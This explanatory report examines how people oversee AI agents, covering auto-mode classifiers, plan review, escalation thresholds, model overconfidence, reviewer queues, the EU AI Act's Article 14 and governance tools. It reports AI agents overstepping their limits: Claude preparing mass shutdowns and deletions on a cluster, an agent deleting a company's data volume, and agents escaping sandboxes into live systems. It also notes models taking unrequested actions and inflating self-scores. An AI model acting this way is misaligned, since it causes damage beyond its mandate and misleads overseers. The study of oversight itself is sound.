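Anthropic has also published examples of actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips.

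We can't tell from these incidents whether people or classifiers are safer, because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind ended without trouble. But the incidents do show how much depends on what the agent can access. With a narrower access key, the PocketOS agent could not have deleted the volume, and with backups stored elsewhere, the company could have restored its data within hours. Separate backups also give whoever is checking more time to catch a mistake while it can still be undone. Containment can fail too. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that escaped their sandbox during cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and broke into live systems.

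### Reviewing plans instead of commands

Claude Code can also write a plan before it changes anything. The user can approve the plan and let auto mode handle the commands, approve it but review each edit, or send it back with comments. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

It would make sense for people to spend their attention on reviewing plans, which are in ordinary language and arrive before the agent has done any damage. The usual prompt instead contains a single raw command, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks among the least informative things a user can be asked to approve. Krentsel and colleagues argue that human judgment will remain a bottleneck because only people can say what they want, and that adding reviewing agents doesn't solve this if they all work from the same incomplete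 instructions.

An approved plan might also reduce the classifier's mistakes about consent by putting the scope of the job in writing. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) offers indirect evidence for this, with a benchmark that measures how often agents do things nobody requested during harmless tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions on this benchmark rose from 0.0% to 17.1% after the removal of an explicit statement of what it was authorised to do.

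But the 39% doesn't show that people catch dangers in plans. Sending a plan back is a normal way to refine it, and a user may just prefer a different design. Anthropic's study planted dangerous commands but no dangerous plans, so there is no catch rate for plans to compare with the 13.6%. People might also start skimming plans if they had to read 50 a day.

A plan can't cover what an agent does when something unexpected happens, either. The PocketOS deletion was an improvised response to a login problem, and no sensible plan would have included it. Users also don't always know in advance what limits they want to set. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of someone who realises only after an agent has paid out its first four-figure refund that refunds need human approval.

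A third group in Yan's experiment suggests a further problem with deciding early. Before the simulated day began, these participants set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action and set no rules (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The reason is unclear, but setting the rules may have made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk.

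Plan review should therefore supplement command review rather than replace it. The user can judge the goal, the classifier can screen routine commands, and a forced prompt can require the user to review the few commands that could do lasting damage to a live system. Making those prompts rare should help, but even early in a session the testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands. The prompt would also have to show what the command would change.

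## Language models deciding when to hand a decision to a person

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's commands. It is cheaper to let an agent decide for itself whether to act or ask a person, but whatever leads it into a mistake may also stop it from suspecting one.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of a system handing off decisions is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an input. Refusing more often reduces errors but leaves more work for somebody else. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version, in which the system minimises its expected loss.

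Chow's rule takes no account of who receives the refused cases, but later research on "learning to defer" does. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) present models trained to either make a prediction or pass the case to an expert, depending partly on what the expert is good at. Suppose a model is 70% sure about each of two invoices, and the manager is right about 95% of invoices like the first but only 60% of those like the second. Chow's rule treats the two alike, but a model that has learned to defer sends the first to the manager and decides the second itself.

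This training needs records of how the expert performs on similar cases. Companies that use a general-purpose language model often skip this training, so the model's tendency to ask a person is whatever its developer's training happened to produce.

### Eight models and four sets of human decisions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose formula set the clerk's escalation threshold in the invoice office, measured this willingness in eight models from four families. The cases came from four large datasets of recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had rated a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films someone preferred. In a second turn, each model received its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

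Each case came with a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The language model could use the hint to estimate how accurate its prediction was likely to be. The researchers fitted a line to the results and found the accuracy at which each language model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. Nobody had told the language models what an error would cost, but the formula gives the cost ratio for which each threshold would be right.

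| Model | Implicit threshold | Suitable if an error costs this many times as much as asking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No ratio |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if it were always right. Model size doesn't predict the threshold. The smaller Qwen model escalated less readily than the larger one, while the smaller GPT-5 model escalated more readily. A company that switches to a cheaper model from the same family could therefore unintentionally change how many cases reach its staff.

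The researchers then removed the hint and worked out which stated accuracy would have produced the same rate of escalation. They took this as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of 304 combinations of model and case type. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The method assumes that removing the hint affects only a model's confidence, but a model might also escalate less because the prompt no longer mentions accuracy.

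Averages can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to its actual average of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments.

### Stating the cost of a mistake

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They also tried letting the models reason for longer. The table gives the share of cases in which the model correctly chose between acting and escalating.

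| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen, because it improved the model's predictions but also made it escalate less. Giving Qwen the cost helped only when the model could also reason about it. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

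Training worked better. The researchers trained the small Qwen model on worked examples that apply the escalation formula step by step, using the accuracy from the hint. It then chose correctly at least 98% of the time on every dataset, including the films, which it had not trained on.

### When nobody supplies the accuracy figure

When the researchers then removed the hint, the trained model's share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model still followed the steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

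The 84% makes the result look better than it is, because it averages over six cost ratios. The threshold is 98% at a ratio of 50 and 50% at a ratio of 2, so an invented figure of 80% will usually lead to the right decision at either ratio. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75% and the exact figure matters, the model was right only 48–68% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

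For anyone hoping to automate escalation, the paper's most important result is that training taught the model to use an estimate of its own accuracy but not to produce one. The hint that supplied this estimate came from thousands of past cases with known outcomes, and companies seldom have anything like it for the case the model is handling.

In the invoice office, a model that misses the haulage firm's new bank account might estimate a 99% chance that the invoice is genuine. If paying a fraudster would cost $5,000 and asking the manager costs $100, the model calculates an expected loss of $50 and pays. If the true chance is 60%, the expected loss is $2,000. A clerk who missed the new account would have no reason to ask the manager either. The company could supply error rates for groups of invoices, such as first payments to a new account, but only for groups that someone has thought of.

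### Agents that have to find the problem themselves

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested more directly whether an agent notices flaws in its instructions. They took 300 programming and database tasks and, in three to five places in each task's instructions, removed information or made it ambiguous or contradictory. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only if the question was about one of these flaws.

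Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the information. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. Claude asked about 61% of the missing details, and GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% of them.

The scoring is harsh because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. A model that independently spots each of four gaps 61% of the time will spot all four in 14% of attempts. The researchers also chose gaps that nobody could fill by guessing, whereas a sensible guess is often good enough in ordinary work. But the share of gaps found doesn't depend on the rule for passing, and it was low for most models.

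Claude asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could read only the task description. Most of the gaps became visible only once work had begun, so an agent that asked all its questions at the start would miss them.

An agent may also fail to stop after encountering a warning sign. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of almost identical tasks, where one task in each pair contained a reason to stop, such as two records that contradict each other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. An agent that always acts or always stops would score zero, and one that chooses at random could expect at most 25%. When the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received the information and carried on.

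Seven models cancelled a customer's flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A model that completed the normal version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the paired version that called for stopping.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. All ten asked the user less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they only judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, and the task setting never mentioned permission. Still, a company that tests its agent with a questionnaire may overestimate how cautious the agent is.

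Three of these models were also tested on cases where a written policy determined whether to escalate, and they got 97–100% right. So a company can get reliable escalation by writing a rule such as "ask before paying any new bank account". This rule would catch the haulage bill, but not an invoice that is odd in some other way.

It may also be possible to train models to notice gaps. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a model with 32 billion parameters for asking well-aimed questions about actual gaps. The model got better at both asking and solving, and practice on one kind of task helped with the other. But people had planted those gaps, and it is harder to train a model to notice problems that nobody has anticipated.

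### Stated confidence in newer models

The models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested were mostly small, and better ones have since appeared. Nobody seems to have repeated the two-turn experiment on these better models, but several studies from late 2026 compared newer models' stated confidence with their results. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

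In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and then try them. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question answering, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) had models name the author of a text.

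| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved geometry problems | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |
| Question answering | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 98% | About 82% |
| Naming an author | Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Naming an author | GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Naming an author | Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% |
| Naming an author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |

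The geometry result probably exaggerates how overconfident models are, because a model that keeps only the problems it is confident about will keep many that it has misjudged. But overconfidence was also common elsewhere. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol were overconfident by 18 and 16 percentage points when judging whether text contained made-up claims.

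Claude models have generally rated their own work more accurately, and have sometimes rated it too low. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 usually scored its finished programming work more than 10 points too low. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that had earned less than 50%.

The escalation formula can fail when a model's stated confidence is 16 points higher than its accuracy. Suppose an error costs a company ten times as much as asking a person, so the model should escalate any case where its confidence is below 90%. A model with a stated confidence of 98% on nearly every case will almost never escalate. If it is right 82% of the time, its errors cost an average of 18% × 10 = 1.8 times as much per case as asking a person, so the company would spend less by sending every case to a person.

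Stated confidence can still help to rank cases. The 17 geometry problems with estimates of 75% or more included 4 of the 9 that the model solved, whereas a random 17 would have included about 2. A reviewer with time for a fifth of the cases could start with those in which the model is least confident. But in one narrow test, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), stated confidence was no guide to correctness for five of six leading models.

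### Why overconfidence doesn't correct itself

A company could correct for a model's overconfidence by recording how often the model is right at each level of confidence. If answers given with 98% confidence are right 82% of the time, the company can use 82% in the formula. But somebody has to check the model's confident answers to measure this, and the workflow doesn't otherwise send those answers to a person.

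*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system that learns whether an answer was right only if it sends the case to an expert. A few lucky results at one confidence level can make that level look safe. The system then stops sending those cases and never gets the evidence that would change the estimate. The proposed remedy is to assume the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows, so the system sends many cases at first and fewer as evidence builds up.

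*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) proposes a simpler safeguard: having people audit a sample from every confidence band, including the highest. Both methods use people's time on answers that are mostly right. Saketos and colleagues also assume that the expert is always correct, but the radiologists and benefit investigators were not always correct.

### Asking someone who is busy

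The basic formula treats the cost of asking as fixed, but that cost can change during a job. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a model that can hand its task to a stronger one, and adds the cost of the remaining work to the formula. If finishing alone would cost another $40 and an error costs $400, the threshold rises by 10 percentage points. Handing over therefore makes more sense near the start of a job than near the end.

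The downside of asking a person also depends on how many others want that person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack a fact they need and share one person they can ask. In each period, an agent can search old records for the fact or do other work, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

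The best policy for an agent with no other work left has two thresholds, both measured in failed searches. The agent should ask once the failures reach the first threshold. While it waits for a reply, it should keep searching until they reach the second.

Suppose a period of delay costs $1, an answer takes $1 of the person's time, a search costs 10 cents, and the person is available half the time. There is a 60% chance that the records contain the fact, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search succeeds 30% of the time, but each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't there, and after five failures the next search has about a 2% chance of success. While a question is waiting, a successful search saves $3 ($1 for the answer and $2 for an average wait of two periods). Another search is worth 10 cents only if its chance of success is above 3.3%, so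 the agent should stop after five failures.

When an agent should ask a person depends on the cost of the interruption itself. If the interruption costs $1.50 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. At $3 it should ask after one failed search, and at $8 after three. An agent that has other work may do best to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. So an agent that asks few questions isn't necessarily using people's time well.

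Wang, Liu and Wang also simulated 864 sets of three or four tasks. Always asking without searching cost 31% more on average than the best possible policy. The excess was 6% when the person was always available and 60% when they were available a quarter of the time. A policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other came within 0.07% of the best possible cost.

They then tried the policies on purchasing tasks carried out by GPT-6.1 Sol. When the person's time was scarce and searching had a low cost, the new policy's average cost was 31.5, against 42.1 for always asking, though results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. The policy, not the model, determined when to ask, and each agent knew from the start which fact it lacked. The experiment therefore tested when to ask, but not whether a model would notice that it needed to.

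### One reviewer and a queue

Suppose a model in the invoice office handles 100 invoices an hour, and the manager can decide six escalated ones an hour. The manager can keep up only if the model settles at least 94 itself, however unsure it is about them. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) gives the general condition that unresolved cases must not arrive faster than the person can deal with them.

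Delays are long even just below the limit, because invoices arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. Under standard assumptions about random arrivals and service times, if the model escalates n invoices an hour, each waits an average of 1/(6 − n) hours for a decision. Escalating one more invoice also delays those behind it, adding a total of 6/(6 − n)² hours of delay.

As before, we assume that the manager's attention costs $100 and a wrong payment costs $400, so the threshold is 75% if there is no queue. We also assume that each hour of delay to an invoice costs another $20.

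| Invoices escalated per hour | Average time to a decision | Delay added by one more | Full cost of asking | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | $113 | 72% |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | $130 | 68% |
| 5 | 1 hour | 6 hours | $220 | 45% |
| 5.5 | 2 hours | 24 hours | $580 | Never ask |

When the manager gets three cases an hour, the queue hardly matters. At five and a half, asking costs more than the mistake it might prevent, so the model should not escalate another $400 problem even if it is sure its answer is wrong. But if a mistake would cost $5,000, the model should still escalate when it is less than 88% sure of its answer. A busy manager should therefore see fewer minor cases and nearly all of the doubtful serious ones. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues that the order of review should depend on the chance of an error, how much is at stake,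 and whether a reviewer could fix the problem.

The table uses long-run averages, whereas Saketos and colleagues derive a rule that sets the threshold from the number of cases waiting at that moment. In their tests on medical questions, accounting for the queue brought no benefit when experts cleared each case before the next arrived, but it mattered a great deal when cases piled up.

Lowering the threshold keeps the queue short by letting the model act on invoices that it would escalate on a quiet day. If the company instead added a second manager, and each took half of the five invoices an hour, the threshold would rise from 45% to about 73%. With only one manager, the model pays every $400 invoice that it considers between 45% and about 73% likely to be right, without anyone checking it.

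## What the EU's human-oversight rule and governance tools require and what they detect

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses, which include hiring, lending and decisions about public benefits. Invoice checking is not on the Act's high-risk list, so the Act doesn't stop a company from letting a model pay doubtful invoices unchecked. Companies also use governance tools to control automated decisions, whether or not a law requires them to.

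### Article 14 clause by clause

Most of Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Providers can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or both.

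The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate. None of the examples in the table comes from a system covered by the Act.

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | Noticing that Allegheny's tool displayed far too few flags |
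| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering that a mammogram the software left unmarked may still show a tumour |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that average earnings don't show what someone earned in a given fortnight |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Screening out a call despite a mandatory flag |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure | Turning off Michigan's automatic fraud decisions |

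Clause (d) applies "in any particular situation", so overseers must be able to override any output, but they don't have to review every one. The clause would have helped the Michigan staff who could see that a debt was disputed but had no power to stop its collection.

Clause (b) is weaker because an overseer can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong answer. A 2010 review of research found that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't specify how a provider should show that oversight is effective.

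The last paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

The second person adds little if the same lookalikes fool both, as with double reading in cancer screening. An explanatory passage in the Act, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, allows one of them to be the person operating the system, which may make their judgments less independent.

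The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

### Deployers' duties and the new dates

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Deployers must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk covered by the Act, they must suspend it and promptly inform the supplier and the authorities. Michigan's unemployment agency had no such duty when judges were upholding only 8% of its findings that claimants had misled it.

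Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. A benefits agency would need to keep them much longer. In Michigan, staff were still reviewing the system's findings two years after the automatic decisions stopped.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for the listed high-risk uses were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

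Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that installs a lending system in November 2027 and never changes its design significantly could avoid Article 14 indefinitely, although other laws would still apply.

### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

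Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules like these can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, including an early draft of the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green first claims that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. A clerk who approves everything can satisfy a policy against solely automated decisions. Discretion often makes decisions worse. American judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's output can increase people's trust in the output even when it is wrong.

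Green also claims that officials use human oversight to justify systems they should fix or reject. In a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it may not change any sentence, and that a score that does change sentences still has the faults that worried the court.

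Oversight can also shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief and the system's suppliers had made the decisions that put it into use.

Green gives strong evidence that oversight often fails, but he doesn't show that it must. He acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners, who had independent information and the authority to act on it, overrode many errors. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test. He shows officials defending algorithms by pointing to human discretion, but he doesn't measure how many of those algorithms they would have abandoned without that defense.

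One reply is to require that oversight be tested. Walter (2023) argued, in a policy brief on the draft AI Act, that people should oversee AI only where there is proof that their oversight prevents harm in that case. Green's own proposal goes further. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. If the oversight didn't work, the agency would have to give up the algorithm rather than use it without oversight.

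The AI Act allows for tests of whether human overseers catch errors. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and the Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. Those guidelines could recommend planting known errors and publishing the share that overseers catch.

### A test with biased recommendations

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has tested whether professionals prevent a biased AI from causing discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times.

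The applicants were 528 other people who had already done a task. For the hiring decisions, they had added up numbers for five minutes. For the lending decisions, they had received a loan, seen it triple in value and decided how much to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had added up more numbers or repaid more money.

Some professionals decided alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

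| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| Gender favoured in their choices | Women | Neither | Men |
| Nationality favoured in their choices | Germans | Germans | Germans |

The professionals with the generic AI had much of what Article 14 requires. The researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, and they were free to choose the other applicant. As a group, they still favoured men.

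Participants often disregarded the AI's advice, a tendency Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but those who had its help earned no more than those who didn't. Resisting the advice lost them most of its benefit and did not protect them from its bias.

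The generic AI never made decisions alone in the experiment, so the results can't show how much discrimination the professionals prevented. They may have prevented a lot, since they followed the AI's advice only loosely. They were also paid to pick good performers, not to prevent discrimination, so an employer that rewarded fairness might get different results.

This kind of bias, like Allegheny's missing flags, is easier to see in the totals than in a single case, where the man and the woman may also differ in age, education and income. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends continuously monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. In follow-up interviews, professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

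### A governance design with an "escalate" function

Many governance tools include a policy engine, software that checks each requested action against written rules and allows or denies it. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that a policy engine is not enough for AI agents, because a series of permitted actions can add up to something nobody authorised.

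Suppose an agent in the invoice office may update suppliers' bank details and pay suppliers. A conventional policy engine would check each request separately and allow both. Tallam's design tracks what the agent has already done, so a rule could forbid it to pay a supplier whose details it changed earlier in the session. The design also tracks who delegated the task to whom. An agent that hands work to another agent can pass on some of its own powers but can't add any.

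The software can intervene at seven points, from planning to writing the audit record. It can allow, deny, pause, modify or roll back an action, escalate it to a person, defer it until a condition is met, or narrow the agent's powers. Rolling back an action would restore a changed supplier record but probably wouldn't recover money that has reached a fraudster.

"Escalate" sends an agent's action to a person. But somebody must still write the policy that decides which actions to send, and the person who receives them must still recognise the problem. Tallam tested the core of the policy engine, which limited delegated powers correctly and produced a usable record in every trial. The whole system has not yet been tested with working agents.

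### One wrong payment that breaks no rule

Suppose the haulage bill with the new bank account is fraudulent. Someone intercepted the haulage firm's real $5,000 invoice and changed the account number. The order and delivery records match, and the company has no rule about new accounts. The bill arrives on the 11th and the payment goes out on the 14th.

| Tool | What happens to the bill | When someone could catch the fraud |
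|---|---|---|
| Audit log | The log records the checks it passed and where the money went | After the real haulier complains, perhaps a month later |
| Policy rule | It passes, because no rule covers it | Before payment, but only for later frauds, once someone has added a rule |
| Confidence trigger | It goes to a person only if the model is unsure about it | Before payment, if the model finds the new account suspicious |
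| Approval gate | It waits until a person approves it | Before payment, if that person notices the account and questions it |
| Random-sample audit | It has about a 5% chance of a thorough check if the company samples 500 of the month's 9,910 payments | Before payment if the company samples early, otherwise too late for this bill |

The log can't prevent the loss, but once the haulier complains, the company can search it for other payments to the same account and find out which checks the bill passed.

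A rule that holds every payment to a new account would be more reliable than a tired clerk. If 50 honest suppliers change banks each month and each check costs $100, the rule costs $5,000 a month, so it pays for itself if it stops one such fraud a month. But the company will probably write the rule only after somebody notices this kind of fraud.

The confidence trigger fails if the model doesn't detect the new account. Giving the model the supplier's payment history might help, because it could then compare the date and account with six years of earlier bills.

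The approval gate gives a person time to notice an error, but whether they notice it depends on what they see. A manager who approves a weekly batch of 2,300 payments from a summary screen won't see one changed account number. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, that a user who approves a general plan can't catch an error in the details of one action. It recommends measuring what overseers detect instead of only checking that an approval button exists.

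A random-sample audit doesn't depend on anyone suspecting the bill, but it is slow. If the fraudster sends one such bill every month, the company has about a 46% chance of sampling at least one within a year. The audit is mainly useful because it can reveal kinds of error that nobody has yet written a rule for.

### Whether these tools replace the reviewer

No published study seems to have measured whether logs, policy engines and approval gates catch the errors that a workflow's former reviewers used to catch, though relevant work could easily go unnoticed in the separate literatures on security, auditing and human factors. The closest evidence concerns AI classifiers, not logs or written rules. Anthropic compared its classifier with paid testers on the same dangerous commands, and in the Spanish screening trial, radiologists found 11 cancers in images the software would have cleared.

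A company could make the comparison itself before removing a reviewer. For a few months, the clerk would keep checking payments without seeing what the tools had flagged, and the company would record the errors she caught that the tools had missed. If the company also worked out which of those errors would have been corrected in time without her, it could directly estimate the safety margin she provides.

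Some companies are already reducing routine review. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Cognizant's chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, says the company is moving away from having people approve transactions that its AI agents start and towards having them review the ones that software flags. In many cases, another agent decides when a person must step in. Hodjat says the company delegates more as its trust in the system grows, but he gives no figures on what the human approvals had caught.

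### Designing agents around the people who oversee them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should give overseers' needs as much weight as the agent's capabilities. Under their August 2026 proposal, developers would change how agents present decisions, and deployers would change how people's jobs are organised.

One of their measures for developers is to have people record their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation. In the invoice office, the clerk would look at the bill before the software displayed its green tick. Even Green, who is sceptical of most oversight, cites evidence that this can improve decisions. At half a minute per invoice, this step would take about 83 hours a month, so the company might reserve it for large or unusual payments. Agents could also group related actions for a person to review together, and software could check anything that doesn't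 require judgment.

Deployers would plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They would also rotate staff, have them do some of the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for how much they approve. The person who approves an action shouldn't benefit from its approval. Dan Leiva, an AI adviser quoted by TechTarget, adds that reviewers must be able to stop a process without being penalised, or nobody will do it.

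The proposal also tries to prevent a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that sounds confident, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Oversight would then get worse without the developer intending it. The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't demonstrate it in a working product.

The position paper argues that better explanations and logs would not solve the problem, because tired people don't read explanations closely and can be misled by them. Better tools also can't fix a job that is too long or that a person lacks the skill to do. The paper's own measures have drawbacks too. Tracking how quickly staff approve things is workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the data to judge performance. Early evidence suggests that users may dislike designs that make them rely less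 on AI. The paper doesn't test its measures as a package.

### The case for ending per-action review

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that people can't approve every action when agents carry out long, complex tasks. It proposes human decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Between those points, people would monitor the agent, review its work in batches and use AI to help them. Approval requirements could loosen as an agent proves reliable.

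People would still have plenty of influence if the judgment before escalation were automated. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers revise an agent's plans, suggest solutions and restrict what it can do before it starts. Article 14 of the EU AI Act wouldn't prevent this automation, except for remote biometric identification, since it requires that people can intervene but not that they approve each action.

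Mitchell and colleagues also favour batch review and limits within which an agent can act alone. The two proposals differ more on when to reduce human involvement. Under the Singapore proposal, the agent's record determines how much approval it needs, while Mitchell and colleagues would also measure whether the people reviewing it are still paying attention.

That measurement matters because a poor reviewer can make an agent look reliable. Suppose an agent makes 10 serious errors in 10,000 actions. If the reviewers catch 8, the company sees a problem and keeps its approval requirements. If they catch none and the damage takes a year to appear, the record looks perfect and the company relaxes the requirements. Planted errors would expose the inattentive reviewers. A thorough audit of randomly chosen actions could also find some of the agent's mistakes, but it would need a very large sample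 if errors were as rare as those in the invoice office.
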